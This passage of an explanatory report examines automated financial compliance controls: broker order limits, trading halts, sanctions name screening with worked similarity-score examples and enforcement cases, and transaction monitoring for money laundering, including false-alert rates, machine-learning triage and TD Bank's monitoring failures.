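
Orders need limits both in dollars and as a percentage of daily trading volume. If $10 billion of a company's shares trade each day, a 20 percent limit alone would allow a $2 billion order. But a dollar limit alone would not have stopped the $18,000 order that crashed a stock in 2023.

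The 500 percent limit in the table comes from a real case. TD Securities (USA) and Cowen, a firm it took over, had inadequate controls from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* doesn't name the firm but evidently describes the same settlement, and it gives the limit as five times average daily volume. The firm later cut the limit to 30 percent. Until July 2025 it also had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks. Cowen had settled with four regulators over the same two faults in 2023 and told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it had not. The new fine was $85,000, or $225,000 together with a related case, small enough that a large firm might regard it as a cost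 of doing business.

No single limit satisfies regulators for every firm. FINRA and Nasdaq found J.P. Morgan's daily volume limits of 25 to 50 percent too high and objected that the firm had not recorded why it chose them. FX News Group's *Nasdaq fines Celadon Financial Group for alleged rule violations* reports that Nasdaq made the same complaint about a smaller broker. A broker that works through a table like the one above, using its own customers' orders, would at least have a reason to give regulators for the limits it chose.

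The Market Access Rule may change slightly. In June 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed repealing a different rule, on trading at prices worse than those available elsewhere, and amending the Market Access Rule because it refers to that rule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) describes the amendment as a conforming change.

### Halting the whole market

When mistaken orders get through anyway, or when investors panic, exchanges can stop trading altogether. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent, except late in the day. If it falls 20 percent, they close until the next day.

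Single stocks have separate halts. Those that US exchanges introduced in 2010 paused a stock after a sharp price move, and a single mistaken trade could trigger them. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* recounts that this happened to Intel and Cisco, among others. Exchanges have since replaced these halts with a moving price band around each stock's recent average price. They reject trades outside the band and pause the stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

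Mistakes can still cause pauses under the newer system. When the New York Stock Exchange failed to hold its opening auctions for some stocks, the resulting price swings triggered trading pauses in 84 of them, and thousands of trades had to be cancelled. The exchange paid a $9 million penalty, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9M for Opening Auction Glitch*.

Trading halts are meant to give investors time to think, but investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The best-known example is the system China introduced in January 2016, which paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 4 January, the system's first day, the fall reached 7 percent about seven minutes after the pause ended. On 7 January this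 took about two minutes, and the regulator suspended the system that evening.

The US market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index did not go on to fall 13 percent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

Neither case shows whether halts speed up selling. A market that has just fallen 5 or 7 percent is likely to keep falling for other reasons, and nobody can observe the same day without the halt. The distance between the thresholds may matter. After the first pause in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market for the day, so investors had good reason to sell quickly. In the US, the next threshold was 6 points away and would have triggered only another 15-minute pause.

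## Matching customers and payments against sanctions lists

Sanctions screening involves comparing names, which is much harder to do reliably than checking a broker's order against a numerical limit. Governments publish lists of people, companies and ships that nobody under their authority may do business with. A bank has to check its customers and payments against those lists, and if it finds a match, it must usually freeze the money.

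Apple, Amazon and two British banks have paid penalties because their software missed names on sanctions lists, in some cases names that were spelled correctly. This happened even though the task looks ideal for software, since the lists are public, a person is either listed or not, and nobody has to decide what counts as "suspicious" or "reasonable".

### From a name to an alert

A bank screens customers when they open an account and again as the list changes, and it screens the names in a payment before sending the money on. The software first converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation and spells out common abbreviations, so that "Ltd." becomes "limited". This step can introduce errors. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, point out that "St." in an address may mean "street" or "saint".

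Spelling is a bigger problem because a Russian or Arabic name has no single correct spelling in the Roman alphabet, so a passport may show one version and the list another. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, warns in its guidance that even the idea of a "true match" becomes complicated across alphabets, abbreviations and aliases. Most software therefore calculates how similar two names are. One common method, Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other. Another, Jaro-Winkler, counts the characters they share and gives extra weight to the beginning.

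If the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen, often between 80 and 95 out of 100, the software raises an alert and holds the payment. A person then compares other details, such as the date of birth, and either releases the payment or confirms the match.

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on reviews of more than 150 UK firms, found weaknesses at this stage too. Some customer records had no date of birth, or a placeholder instead. About a fifth of firms took three to five days to resolve a payment alert, which may leave an innocent customer waiting for the money. Only about six in ten of the firms that screened payments did so in real time, so at some of the others the check may come after the money has been sent.

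### One listed name and five customers

Suppose the list includes an invented man called Aleksei Dorvanov. A bank cleans every name by removing capitals and commas and putting the words in alphabetical order. It then calculates the score as

100 × (1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer name).

"Aleksei Dorvanov" has 16 characters, counting the space. To turn it into "Alexey Dorvanov", the software replaces "k" with "x", deletes "s" and replaces "i" with "y". Three edits out of 16 characters give a score of 81. The bank has these five customers:

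| Name in the bank's records | Who it is | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORVANOV, Aleksei | The listed man | 0 | 100 |
| Aleksei Dorganov | A stranger | 1 | 94 |
| Alexey Dorvanov | The listed man | 3 | 81 |
| Aleksandr Dorvanov | A stranger | 4 | 78 |
| Alexey Dorvanoff | The listed man | 5 | 69 |

The bank's choice of threshold decides which errors it makes:

| Threshold | Alerts | Misses | False alarms |
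|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 80 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold gets all five right, because a stranger called Dorganov scores higher than the listed man under two of his own spellings. Cleaning the names better would help more than choosing a better threshold. If the bank treats "x" as "ks", "ey" as "ei" and "off" as "ov", all three of the listed man's accounts score 100, the strangers stay at 94 and 78, and a threshold of 95 separates them. But this works only for spellings that somebody has anticipated. It also can't clear an innocent man who shares the name Aleksei Dorvanov, which takes his date of birth or a similar detail.

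Small additions to a name also lower the score. If the bank's records say "General Aleksei Dorvanov", the eight extra characters reduce it from 100 to 67. The FCA found that titles had pushed real matches below the threshold in some systems. Other systems skipped one-word names and names containing digits by default, or failed without an alert when a name was too long. Several firms had to ask their software supplier to explain these failures.

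### How Apple and Amazon missed listed names

On 24 February 2015 the US government put SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, on its sanctions list as a drug trafficker. Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day but found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), a notice from the US Treasury's sanctions office, Apple's screening tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

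If a tool keeps the capitals and dots, these two versions are six edits apart and score 40. After the cleaning described above, both become "sis doo" and score 100. Apple blamed the difference in capitalization, but the list entry also appears in the notice as "SIS D.O.O.", so the dots may have mattered too.

Apple had other information that could have identified SIS as a sanctioned company. SIS's address in Apple's records matched the one on the sanctions list. Apple also had the full name of SIS's majority owner, whom the government had listed on the same day as SIS, but it screened only people registered as "developers", and he was an "account administrator". Apple went on to make 47 payments for SIS's apps, including some to companies that had taken over the apps. It settled for $466,912.

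Amazon's software did not flag orders to "Yalta, Krimea", even though Yalta is in Crimea, which was under US sanctions, and "Krimea" is a common alternative spelling. A longer table of place names would have caught those orders, but not the several hundred other instances OFAC (2020) found in which the software missed listed people whose names and addresses were spelled correctly. The orders were mostly for cheap goods and came to about $269,000. Amazon reported the problem itself and paid half that amount, $134,523.

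### A list with most of the names missing

The most serious failure at Starling, a British app-based bank, was a configuration error. From July 2017 to January 2023, its software compared customers only with listed people who were UK citizens or residents. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, or about 1 percent, so even perfect name matching would have missed almost everyone on the list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

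The FCA told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening customers only against sanctioned people with links to the UK, contrary to the bank's own policy. Starling found the error itself nearly two years later, when a review showed that the software had raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers in seven months. The bank also rescreened its customers only every 14 days and checked payments with a tool designed for screening customers. The FCA fined Starling £28.96 million for these failures and for breaching a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers.

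Starling might have noticed the fault sooner if it had counted its alerts. Sanctioned customers are rare, so finding none is normal. Of the firms in the FCA's data that screen, 95 percent had found none since 2022. But a working system still produces false alarms, so if a bank has millions of customers and no alerts, its screening system almost certainly has a fault.

The list also changes, and about a third of the firms the FCA looked at took more than a day to add new names. One bank had screened an outgoing payment, which came back shortly after the sender was sanctioned. The bank did not screen the returned payment against the new list, so it paid the money back to the sender instead of freezing it. Firms must also watch for companies that a sanctioned person owns or controls, which may not appear on the list. The FCA found that some firms had difficulty identifying these companies, and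 that the risk was greater when ownership ran through several layers.

### A match that a person dismissed

On 6 February 2023 a sanctioned British citizen used a UK passport to open an account at Halifax, part of Bank of Scotland, and the sanctions software raised no alert. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), a notice from the UK Treasury's sanctions office, describes how the name on the passport differed from the name on the sanctions list. The first name had one changed letter and one extra letter, the surname had one changed letter, and the middle name was missing.

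But the next day, a different check flagged the customer as a politically exposed person, meaning someone whose public position creates a risk of corruption. That check used a commercial list that included the passport spelling, but the bank had not bought a similar list for sanctions.

A reviewer opened the case on 20 February and found that the customer had been under sanctions. But the EU had removed the customer from its list, and the reviewer wrongly concluded that the UK had too. The bank's instructions did not explicitly require staff to send every possible sanctions link to specialists. Over the next four days another £75,000 arrived in the account, nearly all of the £77,383 involved in the case. OFSI fined the bank £160,000, half of what the fine would have been if the bank had not reported the breach.

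Better matching would have prevented this, and so would a rule that froze the account until a specialist had reviewed it. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) advises firms to make sure front-line staff know when to escalate a case, whom to contact and how.

### Error rates, and what language models add

The penalties concern systems that failed, so they don't measure how often screening works. The FCA has tested firms' systems with names from the UK list. It found that 90 percent of alerts identified the right person or organisation when the name matched the list exactly, and 75 percent did when the spelling differed slightly. The FCA reports these as shares of the alerts raised, so they may exclude names that raised no alert, and firms could catch a smaller share of listed names.

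The FCA reports that rescreening 3.5 million customers during Starling's clean-up produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. Rescreening almost 4 million past payments, including international ones, produced 795,712, or about one for every five payments. At five minutes each, reviewing the payment alerts would take about 66,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Nearly all such alerts are normally false.

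Language models could reduce this work considerably. Allen and Hatfield, researchers at the US Federal Reserve, tested eight of them on 2,756 pairs of company names and street addresses. Half the pairs were true matches, such as "Havin Bank Limited" and "Havin Bank Ltd", and the rest were not, such as "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." Simple similarity scores were often about as high for near misses as for true matches. The larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best conventional method and found 11 percent more of the true matches. Most of their scores were close to 0 or 100, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

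The models were also more than 10,000 times slower, at 0.45 seconds a pair. At that speed, comparing one payment with Starling's 3,088 listed people one after another would take 23 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose using conventional software to decide the easy pairs and passing only the uncertain ones to a language model. In their test, this cut the time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

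The results may not carry over to the hardest cases. The test left out the names of individuals to avoid the problem of transliteration, and it used only countries whose main languages are written in the Roman alphabet. Another language model generated the close variants. Since real customers are almost never on the list, a much smaller share of alerts would be correct in practice than in the test, where half the pairs matched.

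Some organisations already use language models for related work. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a trial in which two models judge whether entries on different watchlists refer to the same person or company. One model makes a decision and the other looks for reasons to doubt it. If they disagree, a person decides. This saves people's time for the doubtful cases, but nobody reviews a mistake if both models agree on it.

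### Stablecoins and a block built into the money

The issuer of a stablecoin can stop payments between people it doesn't know, whereas a bank can stop only the payments that pass through it. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. People hold tokens at addresses on a shared ledger, and a program written by the issuer moves them between addresses. The issuer can add a list of blocked addresses to this program, which then rejects any transfer to or from them. The block covers nearly all payments in the token, apart from trades that an exchange records only in its own books.

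The GENIUS Act, a US law signed in July 2025, requires issuers to have this power. FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) is a proposed rule that sets out the details. According to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. They would also need to be able to obey a "lawful order", such as a seizure warrant, to freeze or "burn" (destroy) tokens. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) add that such orders would cover tokens the issuer has already sold and that others now trade among themselves.

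These requirements were still proposals in early November, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework* reports that the main US bank regulator's rule for issuers, which takes effect on 18 January 2027, leaves sanctions to these separate rules.

An address either matches a blocked one or doesn't, so the program needs no similarity score. Finding out who owns an address is harder. The proposal would require issuers to be able to freeze anyone's tokens but to check the identity of only their own customers. A sanctioned person can create a new address in seconds and move the tokens there before the issuer blocks the old one. A mistaken freeze is also harder to escape than a bank's mistake, because the owner cannot take the frozen tokens to another company.

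## Flagging suspicious payments for investigation

Banks use transaction monitoring to find customers who are disguising the proceeds of crime. They have no government list of money launderers to check customers against, as they do for sanctions, so they look for behaviour that launderers tend to show. Because much of this behaviour is also common among honest people, the monitoring software can only raise a suspicion for staff to investigate. The cash-deposit filters described earlier are a small part of transaction monitoring.

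Most alerts turn out to be unfounded, and banks have spent years trying to reduce their number. Activity that the software never examines is a less visible problem. From 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, left 92 percent of its transactions outside automated monitoring.

### From a payment to a police file

Suppose a student's account normally receives $1,200 a month in wages. One day $8,000 arrives from a stranger, and by evening the student has sent $7,800 of it abroad. She may be a money mule, a person whose account criminals use to pass stolen money along, or she may have sold a car and used the money to pay her tuition fees.

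After both payments go through, the bank's software compares the account's recent activity with a set of rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag any personal account that receives more than $5,000 and sends out at least 90 percent of it within two days. The student sent out 97.5 percent in a day, so the software raises an alert.

An analyst then checks the alert against what the bank knows about the student. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes the next steps at DNB, Norway's largest bank. If the payments look legitimate, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise the bank opens a case on the main suspect and adds any other alerts about the same person. An experienced investigator studies the case and decides whether to report it to the authorities. US banks send their suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, and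 Norwegian banks send theirs to the national economic crime authority.

The student can usually keep using her account until the authorities act. Bank staff are not allowed to tell her about the report, but they can ask her where the money came from. US regulators confirmed this in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Police may use a report to investigate the person it names. Authorities also search large numbers of reports for patterns. For example, FinCEN used 33,904 reports to identify about $12.7 billion of suspicious activity linked to online investment scams run from abroad, according to Morrison Foerster.

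The bank only has to judge whether the transaction was suspicious, and it rarely finds out whether the suspect was guilty, as Jullum and colleagues note. In most figures on monitoring accuracy, an alert therefore counts as "true" if an investigator decided to report it and "false" if someone closed it, even if the customer was a launderer with a good explanation.

The DNB study used 16,942 of the bank's alerts from April 2014 to December 2016, filtered so that each case appeared only once. Staff opened a case on 2,010 of the alerts (12 percent) and reported 750 (4.4 percent). In 2016, Norwegian firms of all kinds reported 8,776 suspicious transactions, 72 percent of them from banks.

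### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are laundering money. Its scenarios flag 80 percent of the launderers and 2 percent of the innocent customers.

| | Launderers | Innocent customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 alerts, or 3.8 percent, concern a launderer. Innocent customers outnumber launderers by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the launderers do. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the bank needs 10,390 hours, about a year's work for six people, and still misses 200 launderers.

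Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,780 | 3.8% |
| The scenarios catch every launderer | 20,980 | 4.8% |
| The scenarios flag 1% of innocent customers | 10,790 | 7.4% |
| The scenarios flag 0.1% of innocent customers | 1,799 | 44% |
| 10,000 customers are launderers instead of 1,000 | 27,800 | 29% |

Catching the last 200 launderers would be valuable, but it would hardly change an analyst's daily work. For nearly half the alerts to be real, the bank would have to flag innocent customers one-twentieth as often.

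The last row matters because nobody knows the true base rate of laundering. Jullum and colleagues cite an estimate, given to the US Congress in 1995, that laundering accounted for 0.05 to 0.1 percent of transactions on the main international payment messaging network. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, assumed on expert advice that 1 percent of accounts and 0.04 percent of transactions were criminal. A bank that found 29 percent of its alerts were real could have better scenarios than a bank with a lower share, or it could have more criminals among its customers.

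### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

In the original example, 96 percent of the alerts are false, and the scenarios flag 2 percent of the innocent customers. Statisticians use the term "false positive rate" only for the second figure, but people in the industry use it for both. A software company could therefore truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 2 percent for a system whose users complain of a rate of 96 percent.

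Even a careful paper may use "false positive rate" in two senses. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) first quotes false positive rates of 95 to 98 percent, meaning the share of alerts that are false. It then sets its own model's false positive rate at 20 percent, meaning the share of innocent accounts the model flags. These rates measure different things, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from them that the model had cut the error rate by more than three quarters.

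People in this field often say that 90 to 98 percent of money laundering alerts are false, but much of the support for this claim is second-hand. Eddin and colleagues take their range from a 2021 publication by Lannoo and Parlour. The BIS Innovation Hub writes of rates "as high as 95%", which gives only the top of a range, and cites a 2024 article by Oztas and others, whose title describes it as a qualitative analysis of views from the industry. Practitioners' views are useful, but they aren't a count of false alerts.

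Actual counts from two banks fall in the range. At the unnamed bank whose data Eddin and colleagues used, investigators had found less than 3 percent of the alerted accounts suspicious, so over 97 percent of the alerts were false. In DNB's thinned data, 95.6 percent were false. OCBC, a Singaporean bank, is a clear exception. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OCBC's old rules for finding money mules were right 61 percent of the time. Those rules looked for one type of offender and produced only 211 alerts a month.

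Broad, rule-based monitoring seems to often have a false alert rate of about 95 percent. The rate depends on what the bank is looking for and how many alerts it is prepared to review, and it counts every unreported alert as false, whether or not the customer was innocent.

### Machine learning as a second filter

A bank can keep its scenarios and use a statistical model to triage the alerts they produce. The model scores each alert, so that analysts see the most suspicious ones first or never see the least suspicious. It learns from past alerts, each labelled with the investigators' decision.

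Eddin and colleagues, most of whom worked for Feedzai, a company that sells such software, tested the idea on about half a million alerted transfers between 400,000 accounts. They trained their models on the oldest 60 percent of the data, chose between them using the next 10 percent, and tested on the most recent 30 percent. The best model cut false alarms by 80 percent and kept more than 90 percent of the alerts that investigators had found suspicious.

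At the bank with 20,780 alerts, those rates would leave 3,996 false alarms and 720 real alerts. Analysts would have 4,716 alerts to review, and 15 percent of them would be real, about four times the original share. But the bank would miss another 80 launderers, bringing the total missed to 280.

Much of the gain came from information about whom an account dealt with. A model that used only each account's own history kept about 80 percent of the suspicious alerts. Adding the number of accounts that it and its partners traded with raised this by 11.6 percentage points. Adding its distance from accounts already known to be suspicious raised it by 13.4 points, but that test assumed that the bank knew the outcome of every earlier investigation immediately, whereas real investigations take weeks. With a seven-day delay, the gain from the distance measure fell to at most 6.4 points. The count of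 trading partners doesn't depend on the outcome of investigations, so the main result still holds, but only narrowly.

In the DNB study, Jullum and colleagues trained their model on transactions up to June 2016 and tested it on the following six months. The model used about 1,100 facts about each transaction to estimate the probability that the transaction deserved a report. These facts included the background of the sender and receiver, their last two months of payments and the outcome of any earlier alerts about them.

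Earlier researchers had usually compared reported cases with randomly chosen ordinary payments. The DNB team added alerts that investigators had reviewed and dismissed, and found that leaving out either these alerts or the ordinary payments could make the predictions worse. It makes sense that the dismissed alerts help, because investigators need help telling suspicious transfers from unusual but innocent ones, while almost any model can tell them from everyday purchases.

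The model outperformed DNB's existing system on a measure the researchers designed for the comparison. However, *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a literature review, describes the shift from rules to machine learning as still more of an aspiration than a reality.

### Newer trials

The tests at DNB and Feedzai replayed old data. OCBC put its model into live use, and the bank's own staff published results from the first month. The model uses 280 facts about each customer to score 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and three analysts review the highest-scoring cases. Zhang and colleagues report that alerts rose from 211 a month under the old rules to 302, and that the share analysts confirmed as money mules rose from 61 to 89 percent. By those figures, the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from 129 to 269 a month.

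This is the strongest result of the group, because the model's alerts went to real analysts who had to act on them. But it comes from one bank and one month, and OCBC didn't randomly assign customers to the two systems. Precision was also high partly because the model produced few alerts. In its designers' test on older cases with known outcomes, about one mule in five scored below the alert threshold. That test could not include mules whom nobody had ever identified.

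OCBC also uses a language model to explain each alert to the analyst in ordinary prose. The bank compared three models on 20 confirmed cases, and the one it chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The models' typical mistakes included overstating how much a fact had contributed to the alert's score, occasionally by a factor of ten. Analysts liked the explanations and found them quicker to use than charts. But a fluent, wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to confirm a bad alert, so staff review samples of the explanations.

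*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model also recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert, and must cite a document or transaction for each claim. The system then changes a key fact, such as by removing a link to a risky account, and checks whether the recommendation and its reasons change to match. On artificial data, nearly all the citations were valid. But the system scored only 0.62 out of 1 on choosing which alerts to escalate, a measure that combines precision with the share of deserving alerts found. It scored 0.76 on the test with changed facts. The system might help an analyst assemble the evidence, but those scores are too low to justify letting it close alerts alone.

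All these systems work inside a single bank, while launderers often move money through several. The operator of a payment system can see transfers between all the banks, though it knows little about the people involved. The BIS Innovation Hub tested how much this wider view helps by simulating a year of payments between 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, including 2,000 laundering schemes. Each model could flag 1 percent of accounts. The banks' models found 44 percent of the criminal accounts and the operator's found 39 percent. Adding the operator's scores to the banks' models raised their result from 44 to 49 percent.

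Those rates are far higher than the 3.8 percent in the earlier example, partly because the simulation had ten times as many criminals per customer. Because 1 percent of accounts were criminal and the models flagged 1 percent of accounts, a model that found 44 percent of the criminals was also right in about 44 percent of its alerts. At the bank with 1,000 launderers among a million customers, a model with the same error rates would flag 440 launderers and about 5,650 innocent people, so only 7 percent of its alerts would be correct.

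### What past alerts cannot teach

A triage model that runs after a bank's detection scenarios receives only the activity they flag. If no scenario covers a certain kind of laundering, there are no alerts about it, investigators label no cases of it, and the model has no examples to learn from. The model's measured accuracy doesn't fall, because the test data is missing the same cases. If a bank reports that its model keeps 90 percent of true cases, that figure counts only cases the scenarios had already found.

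Adding ordinary payments to the training data, as DNB and OCBC did, solves only part of the problem, because nobody investigated those payments. The modellers treat them as innocent because nearly all of them are, so if some involve laundering, the model learns that those laundering methods are normal.

The model may also learn the investigators' habits. DNB's model used a customer's earlier flags and reports as an input, so one mistaken report could make the next more likely. If staff reported doubtful cases as a precaution, a model trained on their decisions would flag similar cases. OCBC's model gave higher scores to older customers, which may reflect who gets recruited as a mule or who was investigated in the past. The bank says it monitors the use of age for this reason.

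Models can sometimes recognise schemes they haven't seen. In the BIS Innovation Hub simulation, the banks' models found 52 percent of criminal accounts in familiar types of scheme and 33 percent in types left out of their training. But the simulation's designers had planted the schemes, so they could label every criminal account correctly, which a real bank can't. Models that had no labelled examples and looked for unusual behaviour found only 6 percent of the criminal accounts, and more than nine in ten of their alerts were false.

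The practical remedy is to investigate some customers whom the system did not flag. Suppose a scenario flags transfers above $5,000. Staff could examine a random sample of 200 customers with transfers between $4,000 and $5,000, and if ten of them deserved a report, the bank would have good reason to lower the threshold. Banks call this threshold testing or testing "below the line". Sampling payments that no scenario covers could similarly show whether the bank needs new scenarios. This testing is expensive, since most of the investigations find nothing, and it is easy to cut from a budget.

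### TD Bank's unmonitored payments

TD Bank had already effectively stopped analysing payments below its alert thresholds when an executive told an internal committee in 2018 that it did "a lot of analysis" there, unlike a rival that had just been penalised for stopping. From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US monitoring scenarios, according to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

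The larger failure was that most transactions did not reach the monitoring software. Since about 2011, it had not received domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques, or transfers between accounts at TD Bank itself. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, it missed 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, or 92 percent of transactions by number and 74 percent by value.

Leaving some payments unmonitored can be reasonable. Many of these were low-risk, and monitoring every salary payment would produce more false alarms. But the bank never systematically reviewed its decision to exclude them after 2008. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic transfers to medium, mainly because it wasn't monitoring them, and an executive then rejected a proposal to start monitoring them.

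Suppose a bank's software checks payments that carry only 26 percent of the money, as TD Bank's did, and its scenarios catch 80 percent of the launderers whose payments they examine. If launderers' money is split between checked and unchecked payments in the same proportion as everyone else's, the bank catches about 21 percent of them. Criminals who learn which payments the bank ignores will be caught less often.

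Even some payments that passed through the software had little chance of raising an alert. In 2020 TD Bank added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two scenarios designed for bank wires, which flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Personal customers could move at most $10,000 through Zelle in any 30 days, so they could hardly ever trigger these scenarios. The bank nevertheless told its regulator in 2021 that it was monitoring Zelle with scenarios. Customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle, almost all of it effectively unmonitored.

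Cost was a major reason. TD Bank expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, and an analyst has to review every alert. Between 2014 and late 2022, the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. For transfers to high-risk countries, executives approved only threshold changes that would not increase the number of false alarms. If a bank judges its monitoring by the number of false alarms, it can improve its results by monitoring less.

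Three money laundering networks moved about $671 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, brought cash to the counter, including $372,000 at one New York branch on 21 July 2020 and $290,000 at another the same day. Several monitoring scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses might have flagged the accounts he used, but the bank had switched them off in 2011 for recalibration and left them off for 11 years.

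Branch staff noticed Sze anyway. One manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Reports on unusual purchases of bank cheques also repeatedly flagged accounts in his network. The executive who received them said she had not read them carefully because she thought others were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. Sze had also given employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. Better software would have made his activity harder to overlook, but employees would still have had to act on the warnings.

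The bank and its parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in the criminal case, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. FinCEN assessed a further $1.3 billion, its largest penalty against a bank. It also required an independent monitor for four years and a review of old transactions to find those the bank should have reported.

### Reporting too much

A penalty on this scale gives other banks a strong reason to report whenever they are in doubt. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a customer is laundering money and that the bank will be fined $1 million for failing to report it. Closing the case without a report then has an expected cost of $20,000. If a report costs $500 in staff time, she will file it, even though she is 98 percent sure that nothing is wrong. Almost all of the burden of a useless report falls on the authorities,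 who have to read it or search past it, and on the customer, who may lose the account.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, has argued for years that supervisors focus too much on whether banks follow procedures and too little on whether their reports help the police. It wants authorities to judge banks by whether they provide useful information about the most serious crimes. Its members would save money under such a system, so its argument calls for some caution, but current supervision does give banks an incentive to put following procedures ahead of writing useful reports.

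Heavy penalties for missed reports may lead a bank to report nearly everything it notices and to avoid noticing more. Once an alert exists, there is a record that somebody saw it, so closing it without a report is risky. If the monitoring software never checks a payment, there is no alert, no record and no analyst to pay. This may be why TD Bank reported too little, even though the penalties encourage over-reporting. Regulators can counter this avoidance only by checking which payments are monitored, as well as how individual alerts are handled.

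### The 2026 US proposal

The US Treasury wants to let banks spend less effort on low risks. FinCEN issued a proposed rule on 7 April 2026, and three banking regulators issued matching ones the same day. The Federal Reserve followed in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals. FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). A separate proposal from 17 November concerns how banks identify the owners of corporate customers, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026).

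Under the April proposal, supervisors would judge the design of a bank's programme separately from its operation. A bank would comply if it set up a programme suited to its risks, kept it up to date and carried it out "in all material respects". FinCEN acknowledges that no institution can detect and report every potentially illegal transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Examiners and auditors could not replace a bank's reasonable judgement with their own, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*. The banking regulators would have to consult FinCEN before taking significant action.

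This could reduce defensive reporting, because an examiner would have less reason to pursue a single closed alert. But the proposal leaves the rules on suspicious activity reports unchanged, so an investigator with a doubtful case would have the same legal duty as before. FinCEN also still imposes large penalties for wilful violations. In August 2026 it assessed a $125 million penalty against UBS Financial Services, a record for a broker.

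FinCEN's proposal seems to leave room to punish a bank that calls a whole class of payments low-risk and stops monitoring it, as TD Bank did. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists FinCEN's examples of a material failure, which include controls that a bank repeatedly fails to carry out for lack of resources, and risk assessments that leave higher risks without adequate cover. TD Bank's conduct would fit both examples. A less extreme case would be harder to judge, but a bank could defend its choice much more easily if it had sampled the payments it chose not to monitor.

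## Checking security settings and collecting proof for auditors

A bank that samples the payments it doesn't monitor can show the results to its examiners. Companies that hold other people's data need similar proof, because their customers, banks and governments want to know that the data is safe but can't inspect the computers. Security teams use software that reads the settings on their machines, compares them with a list of requirements and saves the results for an auditor. Most of these checks are detective, but some cloud systems reject an unsafe setting before it takes effect, as Amazon's block on public buckets does.

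The results usually appear on a dashboard, with a green mark beside each requirement that passed. The mark means only that a test ran and found nothing wrong. The required control might still be missing from a machine the test didn't reach, and even a control that is in place everywhere might not stop an attacker. A manager who sees only green marks may therefore overestimate how secure the system is.

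### What a cybersecurity framework contains

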